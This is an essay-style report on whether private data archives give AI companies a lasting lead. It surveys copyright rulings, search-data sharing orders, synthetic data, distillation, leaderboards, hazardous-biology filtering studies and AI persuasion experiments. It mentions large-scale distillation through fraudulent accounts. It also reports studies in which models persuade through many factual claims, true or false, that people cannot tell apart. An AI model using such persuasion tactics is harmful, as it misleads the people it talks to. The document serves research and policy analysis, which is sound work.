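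Training on private mail also carries a practical risk, because models sometimes repeat passages from their training text and could reveal the mail to strangers. Educating Silicon expects responsible companies to avoid such data for this reason, but notes that intelligence agencies might not. That possibility matters for the claim about ownership, because a government that took over Google would also acquire the mail archive, and would be better placed than a private owner to change the rules that protect it.

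Copyright is the main obstacle to using books. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), an American appeals court allowed Google to scan whole books to make them searchable and show short excerpts. The court called this fair use, the exception in American law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The case did not concern training a model that writes new text.

Judge William Alsup took up that question in *Bartz v. Anthropic* in June 2025. He ruled that training on books was fair use, and that Anthropic had been entitled to buy millions of printed books, cut them up and scan them. But he held that it was not fair use for Anthropic to download more than seven million copies from pirate libraries and keep them. Later that year the company agreed to pay the authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement covers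 only what Anthropic had already done and gives it no licence for future training.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in favour of Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, another case about training on pirated books, mainly because the authors had offered little evidence that the model harmed their sales. He thought other authors with better evidence could win. Both rulings came from trial courts, so other judges need not follow them.

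Alsup's ruling weakens the claim about corporate corpora more than the other ruling does, because it gives a rival a lawful way to rebuild much of Google's library for far less than a frontier lab spends on chips. Rare and out-of-print books from research libraries would be harder to replace. In the European Union, copyright owners can reserve their works from commercial text mining, and since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Developers report size on the official form only in broad bands, the largest being "more than 10 trillion tokens", so the summaries will not show whose corpus is bigger.

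### What users add to a corpus

A service with many users produces new data every day, whereas a scanned library stays the same size. A search log records the query, the results shown and the one the user chose. If the user comes back quickly and tries another link, the first was probably a poor answer. Millions of people label examples for the company this way without meaning to. A chatbot's log is more informative because users often explain what was wrong with an answer or ask for a correction. Developers can use these exchanges to find a model's weaknesses and to train it to prefer the answers people accepted.

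This kind of data no longer belongs mainly to Google. ChatGPT has reportedly reached 1.2 billion weekly users, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT queries that lead to a web search now equal about a fifth of Google's search volume. UA.News' *ChatGPT web search reaches 20% of Google’s volume* notes that OpenAI did not say where it got its figure for Google, so the ratio is uncertain. Both OpenAI and Anthropic train on consumers' conversations unless the users opt out. A company with a good enough product can evidently build a large stream of user data in a few years, even without an old archive.

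The value of such data in search depends on how common the query is. Klein and colleagues (2022), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, compared Google with a small search engine, which did about as well on popular queries but worse on rare ones. They then kept the small engine's algorithm fixed and varied the amount of user data it received, which confirmed that a lack of data explained the difference. Even a small engine soon gets enough clicks on a popular query to show which results people want, but it may have none for a rare query.

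Old data seems to lose its value fairly quickly. *Search Engines and Data Retention* (Chiou and Tucker, 2017) found little sign that results became less accurate when search engines kept their logs for less time. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott and colleagues, 2025) used Microsoft's search records to estimate that Google's click data would improve Bing, Microsoft's search engine, only modestly.

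Google's scale may still be valuable despite these studies, because rare queries are very numerous. In his 2024 ruling against Google, Judge Amit Mehta cited a comparison of 3.7 million distinct queries in which 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. But all of this evidence concerns the ranking of web pages. The claim about AGI would need evidence that search logs help a general model to reason or do research, and these findings provide little.

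### Orders to share search data

Mehta found that Google had illegally kept a monopoly in search. He ordered it to give qualified rivals parts of its web index and data on how users interact with its results, to restore competition. Rivals can also license Google's search results for a limited share of their queries. In *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, Sharma (2026) puts the limit at 40% in the first year and says it falls over the five-year licence. He argues that the shared data is useful only if it is recent, and that rivals will still have to build much of their own infrastructure.

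The order took effect in February 2026. Google had asked for a delay in January, arguing that it could never recover trade secrets once it had disclosed them, as PC Gamer's *'People use Google because they want to, not because they’re forced to'* reported. In May Mehta refused to pause the order because any sharing was still months away. Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case* reported that rivals would get a one-time snapshot of the data, and that the government must give the court 45 days' notice before sharing starts. Google could then ask for a pause again.

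Google has also appealed the whole ruling. If it loses, it wants the court at least to exclude AI companies such as OpenAI, which it says are succeeding without its data (MacRumors, *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine*, 2026). Google filed its last written argument on 19 October (Koenig, *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win*, 2026). Both sides asked the appeals court to hear the case as soon as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). Meanwhile, Google told the trial court that the government's proposals went beyond what Mehta had ordered (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

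The European Union has gone further. Its Digital Markets Act requires Google to share search data with other search engines on fair terms, and the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* ended on 16 July 2026 with a decision on how Google must do so. Chatbots that can search the web also qualify for the data. The European Commission (2026) said that Google should share the same data it collects to improve its own search, after anonymising it. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that rivals will receive daily records for five years at a price based on cost. Because search data ages quickly, a daily supply should be worth much more than the single American snapshot.

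The dispute centred on rare queries, which are the most valuable to a small rival but also the most likely to identify a person. The Commission rejected Google's proposed filters, which would have removed more than 90% of unique queries. The Commission's own method removes some very long queries and some with rare words, deletes exact times and replaces precise locations with larger regions. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) supported the plan as a way to reduce the advantage Google gets from its size. According to Haber's *Google’a AB darbesi* (2026), Google has asked a court to annul the decision, citing users' privacy.

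The EU's decision will not give anyone a new pretraining corpus. It opens Google's search data but none of its other data, and only for use in search. *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals* (Southern, 2026) reported that chatbot companies may use the data to improve their search functions but not to train general AI models. Proposals to open corpora for training would have to go well beyond this.

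In a separate European case, the Commission began investigating in December 2025 whether Google had broken competition law by using publishers' web pages and YouTube videos for its AI services. The Commission said that people who upload videos to YouTube must let Google use them for this purpose, while YouTube's rules bar rival developers from doing so. In September 2026 it asked publishers whether they would use a new Google setting that lets them opt out of AI features in search, according to The News International's *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026).

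The investigation was still open on 29 October, when five French organisations representing publishers and online marketers added a complaint. They say that Google introduced its AI summaries in France in July without negotiating with them. Journal du Net's *Les éditeurs en ligne portent plainte contre Google* reported that traffic to publishers' sites had fallen since, by amounts that varied widely between sites. The Commission can fine Google up to 10% of its worldwide revenue (Rijo 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). Google's corpus would be affected more if publishers and video makers could refuse AI training without losing their place on Google Search or YouTube. Google would then have to ask for much of its best material on the same terms as everyone else.

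## Substitutes for a private corpus, and whether data-rich firms have led

A company without a large archive has quicker ways to get training data than court orders. It can generate new text with a model, train on the answers of a rival's model, train a model on tasks that a program can mark, or pay experts to produce data. Each option still depends on human writing at some stage, but none requires the company to own a library or a mail service.

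### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is training text that a model wrote. A developer gives a model a source document and asks for a new version, such as a plainer summary or a set of questions and answers. Software then discards the bad results, and the developer mixes the rest with ordinary text.

Rewriting a text helps a model learn the facts in it, though the original must still supply those facts. A model that reads the same sentence many times tends to memorise its wording, while several versions give it more chances to learn the fact itself. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, tested this for its 2025 report on Kimi K2. An early version of the model answered 23.8% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, after training ten times on the same encyclopedia-style text, and 28.9% after training once on each of ten rewritten versions.

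Training on model output can cause model collapse, because a model reproduces common patterns more reliably than rare ones. Suppose one sentence in 10,000 mentions an obscure fact, and a model learns this frequency perfectly. If it then writes 10,000 sentences, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact, in which case a second model trained only on those sentences could not learn it. Each further round loses more, until the text becomes repetitive or meaningless.

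Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, produced model collapse by training each small language model on the output of the one before. The damage was much milder when they kept 10% of the original human text in every round. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that the error stopped growing if they added each round's output to the earlier data instead of replacing it. Companies that keep their old web crawls can do the same, so collapse is more of a danger to careless developers than a limit on synthetic data.

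Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models to measure the benefit of synthetic data in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. When data was plentiful, models trained on one-third rewritten web text and two-thirds natural text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on natural text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on natural text, and training on model-written, textbook-style text alone gave notably worse results on many subjects. A generating model of about eight billion parameters could be as useful as a larger one, so a company does not need a frontier model to make this kind of data. It still needs natural text for the other two-thirds of the mixture, but anyone who crawls the web can collect that much.

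### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The developer sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to predict that text. A few thousand good solutions can teach a model more about solving problems than a much larger amount of web text, which seldom includes every step.

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that grew out of a hedge fund, published a paper on its R1 model that compared two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The Alibaba model solved 72.6% of the problems on a 2024 American mathematics competition after training on 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. With reinforcement learning and none of R1's answers, it solved only 47.0%, or about eight fewer of the competition's 30 problems.

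A second experiment that year bears more directly on Google. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 questions with reasoning written by Google's Gemini, and used them to train another Alibaba model for 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's score on the same competition rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when the researchers made it reason for longer. Outsiders could therefore copy some of Gemini's skill without seeing any private data Google had used to train it.

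A company can forbid others to distil its model, but enforcement is difficult. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Even at 5,000 tokens each, those exchanges would total 80 billion tokens, about half a percent of a 15-trillion-token corpus. Distillation needs relatively little text because the model being trained has already learned language and general knowledge in pretraining. It also requires someone else to have built a better model first, so a developer can use it to follow a leader closely but is unlikely to take the lead that way.

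### Reinforcement learning on tasks that can be scored

Reinforcement learning does not have that limit, because the reward comes from the task and not from a better model. DeepSeek's method shows what it needs instead. The model attempts the same problem several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward r, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training program then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

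A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and attempts with a negative A less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an A of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. Practice can therefore help only if the model already solves the problem occasionally, and that initial ability comes from pretraining.

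DeepSeek applied the method to a model it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. The model's score on the mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. People had written the problems and their answers, but no one had to write the reasoning that produced the gain.

Other experiments from 2025 suggest that the pretrained model already had much of the ability behind such a gain. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues raised a small Alibaba model's score on 500 mathematics problems from 36.0% to 73.6% by training it on a single problem. One problem cannot teach that much mathematics, and part of the improvement came from giving answers in the right format.

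In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues even assigned rewards at random. A larger model from the same Alibaba series still gained 21.4 percentage points, against 29.1 with correct rewards, but models from other families gained little or nothing. The outcome seems to depend heavily on the text a model was pretrained on. A company short of mathematical text may therefore also gain less from reinforcement learning.

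Still, the method has probably contributed more to recent progress than any new archive. Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models, which developers train in this way to work through a problem before answering, have gained 14 points a year on its Capabilities Index since September 2024, while the best non-reasoning models gained 6. But in an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration in progress to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out, so something else may have contributed.

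### Bought and commissioned expert data

Many tasks have no answer that a program can check. For these, a company can pay doctors, lawyers or engineers to write example answers, choose the better of two answers, or list what a good answer must contain. For HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in May 2025, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging answers in 5,000 medical conversations. Such criteria can also provide the reward in reinforcement learning, with a second model checking each answer against them.

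In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) assembled more than 10,000 scoring guides, some written by people and some by models, and used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter model on about 5,000 examples. The model's average score on open-ended tasks, such as creative writing, rose by 5.2 percentage points. Reinforcement learning has produced far larger gains in mathematics, which supports the view that human judgement will keep its value longest in tasks that can't be scored automatically.

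Expert data costs too much to replace a pretraining corpus. If a specialist earns $100 an hour and writes 1,000 tokens in that time, a billion tokens cost $100 million and a trillion cost $100 billion. Companies instead buy small amounts to improve models they have already pretrained. Even Meta, which owns a huge archive, seems to need such data. In June 2025 it paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a supplier of commissioned training data, partly to hire Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang.

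Grogan (2026) argues from developments like these, in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, that pretraining text is a shared resource that gives no company an advantage, and that a lasting data advantage could come only from fine-tuning and from records of how customers use a model. The experiments support the second claim fairly well, but they do not show that extra pretraining text is worthless. Grogan also exaggerates how cheap it has become to catch up. His figure of under $6 million for R1 is roughly what DeepSeek reported for the final training run of the base model, and it excludes the cost of earlier research.

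### Which companies have held the record

If a private corpus gave a large advantage, the companies with the most text should have led. The Epoch Capabilities Index allows a rough check. It is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, 18 models had the highest score of any model when they came out, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI made 13 of them, Anthropic three and Google two. Meta, xAI and Microsoft made none. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro held the record for 16 days in spring 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro held it for 23 days that autumn, together about 3% of the period, while OpenAI's models held it for about 80%.

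The best model of each major company at that date was as follows.

| Company | Best model | Released in 2026 | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.3 | 154.7 to 159.7 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August | 157.1 | 155.2 to 159.6 |
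| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 2 August | 156.4 | 154.6 to 158.3 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 12 August | 156.2 | 154.5 to 158.3 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 13 August | 155.2 | 153.5 to 157.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August | 155.2 | 153.4 to 157.8 |

Neither of the two leaders runs a large social network or a mail service. Moonshot, which also has no archive comparable with Google's, scored about the same as Google. But the intervals overlap so much that the order of the lower six companies is uncertain.

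The list of record holders is also a little unstable, because Epoch AI recalculates all the scores together whenever it adds new results, and even an old model's score can change. Another edition of the index puts GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 at 161.0. With those scores, Anthropic would lose the June record, but neither Meta nor xAI would gain one.

The record has risen at least twice more since September. Lee's scores put GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, which came out two days earlier and probably held the record in between. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, according to Globaia, a website that charts the index. Epoch's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also names Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two. Counting Fable 5.1, that makes at least 21 records by the end of November.

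Google may have set a third record during the autumn. It released its Gemini 4 models then, and Globaia counts 12 changes of lead between companies, one more than the models named here account for. Google did lead for a time on a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Fable 5.2 had overtaken Gemini 4 Carbon there. Only two months earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) had ranked Google seventh among AI companies, behind Meta, xAI, Moonshot and the Chinese company Z.ai.

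Google could not have added much to its library of books or its copy of the web in two months, so a rise from seventh place to first has more to do with when a company finishes a new generation of models than with the text it holds. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, a model has typically stayed at the top for only about seven weeks since GPT-4 lost first place in February 2024.

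Google did better on Epoch's separate list of models that do not reason before answering, which depend more on pretraining. Five models set a record on that list between September 2024 and February 2025, and three of them were Google's. This is what one would expect if Google's text helped most in pretraining. But one of Google's records, set by about 2.7 points, lasted only four weeks, and the other two were each set by less than a point. The interval for one of the three models also runs from 124 to 137, so these records are at most weak evidence that Google's text helped.

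### Open-weight models and the Chinese labs

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, show how quickly companies outside the leading group can follow it. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average, or 8 points on the index. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points, so the gap had not been closing.

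The lag was once much longer. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* recounts that Meta's largest Llama 3 model took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's first reasoning model after four months. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fits the recent pattern, arriving a little over four months after OpenAI first passed K3's score with GPT-5.4 Pro in March. By the same measure, the August models from Meta and xAI were about six months behind, although both companies have far more private text than Moonshot.

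Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two open models, Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3, could do many of the coding and agentic tasks that had made Anthropic so much money. They did not think R1 had been useful for such work in 2025.

General scores may make the followers look closer than they are. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune a model to well-known tests, and mentions some evidence that makers of open-weight models do so. The gap is wider on less familiar tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in reasoning about photographs of half-assembled furniture. Even a seven-month lag would be too short to suggest that the leaders own text that nobody else can replace.

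### What the record can and cannot settle

Besides data, the most obvious difference between the companies is compute. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that xAI used 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4 in 2025 and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. Grok 4 had more than seven times the compute and all the public posts on X, but it scored 147, and GPT-5 scored 150 a month later. DeepSeek nearly matched Grok 4's score five months after its release, with less than a hundredth of the compute. xAI's larger corpus and additional chips did not make up for whatever it lacked, which was most likely training methods and skilled people.

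Meta's history supports the same conclusion. In July 2024 its best model, reportedly trained without Facebook or Instagram posts, was one point below the record. The next generation, in April 2025, used public posts and was almost 12 points below the record, though a fairer comparison is with the best model that did not use reasoning, which it trailed by about 5 points. Meta then hired Wang and rebuilt its AI group around him. A year later its new model was 6 points below the record. Meta's archive was much the same throughout, so the recovery must have come mainly from other changes.

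An important weakness of these comparisons is that they test only the text companies train on, not all the text they hold. Developers all crawl much the same web, and if Google and Meta have kept private mail and messages out of training, as they promise, the record gives no evidence of what those would add.

Companies also have different aims, so a ranking of their best products reflects only imperfectly what each could build. Google releases many small, cheap models, and the one in the table belongs to its inexpensive Flash line. OpenAI's record holders include several "Pro" versions, which use much more computing for each answer.

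Another objection is that a private corpus may matter little while there is enough public text for everybody, but a great deal once there is not. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this shortage will most likely come around 2028, so nearly all of the record predates it. The objection is reasonable and cannot be answered from past scores. If it is right, Google and Meta should begin to hold the lead for longer as public text runs short, and open-weight models should fall further behind. Neither has clearly happened yet, and developers will meanwhile get better at making synthetic data and at reinforcement learning.

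### Hanson and Yudkowsky on content and architecture

The question of whether data or design matters more predates language models. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether one AI project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world. Hanson thought it unlikely because, in his view, a capable mind depends mostly on content, a vast stock of facts, skills and methods that no single insight can supply. He admired Cyc, a project that had been entering common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand since 1984.

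Yudkowsky gave more weight to architecture, the basic design that lets a system learn. He pointed out that human brains differ only modestly from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans can do science. A small team that found the right design might therefore need little stored knowledge at the start, because its system could learn the rest itself, perhaps very fast.

Yudkowsky later took DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero as support for his view. In 2017 this program learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without any record of human games. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Hanson replied that success in one game is little evidence of general ability, which might still require a great deal of content.

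Language models partly support each of them. They need trillions of tokens of human writing before they are useful, as Hanson's view would suggest. But they learn from it through one fairly simple design, without hand-coding like Cyc's, and reinforcement learning then adds skills that nobody wrote down. The result with a single training problem shows how closely learning from text and reinforcement learning are connected, since practice brought out an ability the model had already acquired from text.

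The claim about corporate corpora combines Hanson's premise, that content matters most, with Yudkowsky's conclusion, that one company could pull far ahead. Hanson himself, starting from that premise, expected AI developers to trade content and tools, as firms in other industries do, so that none would get very far in front. The short leads so far fit his expectation better, although much of the sharing happens through distillation, without the owner's consent.

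## How a corpus could make a system more dangerous

A private corpus that gives its owner only a short lead could still make the owner's system more dangerous. Reaching AGI early may leave less time for safety work. The text may also contain hazardous knowledge, help a model influence people, or teach it to behave badly. The right remedy depends on whether the danger comes from the corpus's size, its content, or one company's exclusive access to it. For example, sharing a corpus with rivals would end a monopoly but also spread any dangerous content.

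### Time for safety work

Safety work includes finding out what a model can do, checking that it behaves as its developers intend, and protecting its weights from theft. Suppose this work needs another 36 months, and the leading companies would all reach AGI in 30 months without a private corpus. If one company's corpus lets it reach AGI in 24 months, and it starts using the system immediately, 12 months of safety work will remain instead of six.

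If the company waits six months, AGI comes into use no earlier than it would have without the corpus. Researchers can also spend those six months testing the real system instead of guessing about it from weaker ones. The lead makes the time available for safety work more useful, but does not add to it unless the rivals slow down too.

The corpus reduces the amount of safety work done before AGI only if it brings AGI forward and speeds up safety work by less. At present it probably has little effect on when AGI arrives, because rivals can largely make up for having a smaller corpus. But safety work may well lag, because the speed-up METR estimated at Anthropic was on well-defined tasks, and much safety work is not well defined.

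A company can use its lead to be cautious only if it knows that it is ahead and by roughly how much, which is difficult when rivals keep their best models unreleased. It must also be willing to give up revenue while it waits, and it must prevent rivals from catching up by stealing the weights or distilling the model. It would have to restrict its own use of the system too, since a dangerous model can do harm inside the company, and using it for research would bring the next, stronger model sooner. A lead of a few months might allow some useful testing, but recent leads have usually been shorter.

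A large corpus shortens the path to AGI, but only a company that keeps the corpus to itself gains a lead that would give it time to be cautious. If a government opened the corpus to every developer, they might all reach AGI sooner and find it harder to delay for safety. This is a drawback of sharing the corpus, though a small one if the extra text saves little time.

### Hazardous knowledge

Another worry is that a model could learn enough biology from its corpus to help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Researchers have tested the effect of removing the relevant text before training.

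O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, the researchers listed technical terms from 24,453 biology documents and flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining collection. A milder filter ran flagged documents from the last 50 billion tokens through a small classifier model and restored those it classified as not really about a hazardous subject. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

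The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon maker would need to know. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone. In a harder version, where the models judged each answer without seeing the alternatives, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

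The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the finished models on text about hazardous topics. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. An attacker who can run a few hundred steps could probably run many more, but suitable text may be hard to get. Producing the harmless documents and test questions used in this research cost more than $200,000.

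O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data could still use hazardous information when given a passage containing the answer. A separate safeguard that scrambles a model's processing of such material prevented this, but no combination of defences worked once a model had been trained further and then given the passage. A filtered model that can search the web may therefore find much of the information removed from its training data, although its user could also search for the same pages.

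Anthropic's researchers got a smaller effect when they used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). Accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's measured advantage over chance. General knowledge, coding and prose did not get significantly worse. The unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance, so the experiment is a weak guide to what filtering would do to a model that knows the subject well. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether further training would restore the lost knowledge.

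Filtering a corpus is hard partly because dangerous sentences can appear in otherwise harmless documents. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth.

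Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging, but a frontier model is hundreds of times larger than any of those tested. Token filtering also slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology, the subject closest to the one Rathi and Radford removed. Filtering out dangerous virology might likewise make a model less useful to vaccine researchers.

A large corpus can make filtering easier. Chen and colleagues replaced the text they filtered out with text from a bigger pool, which kept the amount of training text constant, while O'Brien and colleagues had to repeat some of theirs. A company with text to spare can accept a filter that discards too much. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the big AI companies could filter their data in this way but are too secretive for anyone to know whether they do. OpenAI has said it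 filtered hazardous biology out of the training text for its open-weight model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing explicit material and personal data but leaves filters for individual harms to future work.

### The laboratory trial

Knowing the answers to questions about biology is different from being able to do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested practical ability with a randomised trial in Massachusetts. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that resembled the steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

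Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no AI models (6.6%). That difference is too small to distinguish from chance. The trial's designers had expected about 40% of the AI group and 19% of the internet group to succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds.

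Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% managed to grow cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI users reached more of the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large benefit from those models is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is quite possible.

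Novices did much better with AI when the work stayed on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks with expert scores. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them, so some of the novices' failures came from not knowing how to use the models. Laboratory work also requires manual skill. Both groups in the Massachusetts trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

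The trial's participants received GPT-5 only in the last weeks, and much stronger models have come out since. The result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025 but should carry little weight in judging a frontier model today.

Together, the experiments show that this danger comes from what a corpus contains. Whether a model is hazardous depends on a relatively small body of specialised text, much of it public, so a company could train a hazardous model without Google's archive. A private archive would add to the danger if it held unpublished laboratory methods, or if a model could learn manual technique from millions of hours of video. The second possibility is speculative, but it would apply to Google more than to any other company. Leaving such material with one careful owner would be safer than sharing it.

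### Influence over people

A company that knows a great deal about its users might train a model to manipulate them. This worry raises two questions, whether AI is unusually persuasive and whether personal data makes it more so.

The evidence on the first part is strong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human, and rated it again. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers.

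AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. The models wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When held to human speed and length, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against AI. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect very well, whether or not the claims were true, and the people being persuaded could hardly tell true claims from false ones.

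AI also did better than human canvassers when money was at stake. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, while talking to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the canvassers had a measurable effect on donations. A single conversation therefore has limited lasting effect, but these experiments did not test the daily contact with a chatbot that many users now have.

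The best evidence on personal data comes from an earlier set of experiments with 76,977 people, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers compared several ways of making a model more persuasive. To personalise it, they gave the model the person's initial opinion and reasons, or trained it on conversations that also recorded details such as age and party. They also trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most.

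| Change to the model | Average gain in persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personalisation | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.59 |
| Instruction to supply facts and evidence, compared with a plain instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
| Reward model choosing the replies, in open-weight models | 2.32 |

No method of personalisation added more than one point. The reward model helped the developers' own closed models less, by about 0.6 points on average, but it made a small open-weight model (eight billion parameters) about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Someone who wanted a persuasive model would therefore gain more from a modest set of well-chosen data than from a vast corpus or personal data on each voter.

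Smaller studies of personalisation have had mixed results. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites short online debates in which AI with a profile of its opponent changed minds more often than human debaters did. But AI can also beat humans without a profile, so this comparison does not show how much the profile helped. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites research in which messages matched to people's personality or values beat generic ones, but also large studies that found little benefit. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, AI-written advertisements on Meta's platforms did not attract significantly more engagement when tailored to four demographic groups.

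*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that personalised donation appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of its two studies. In both, appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. A company with accurate records would make fewer such mistakes, which modestly supports the worry about Google and Meta.

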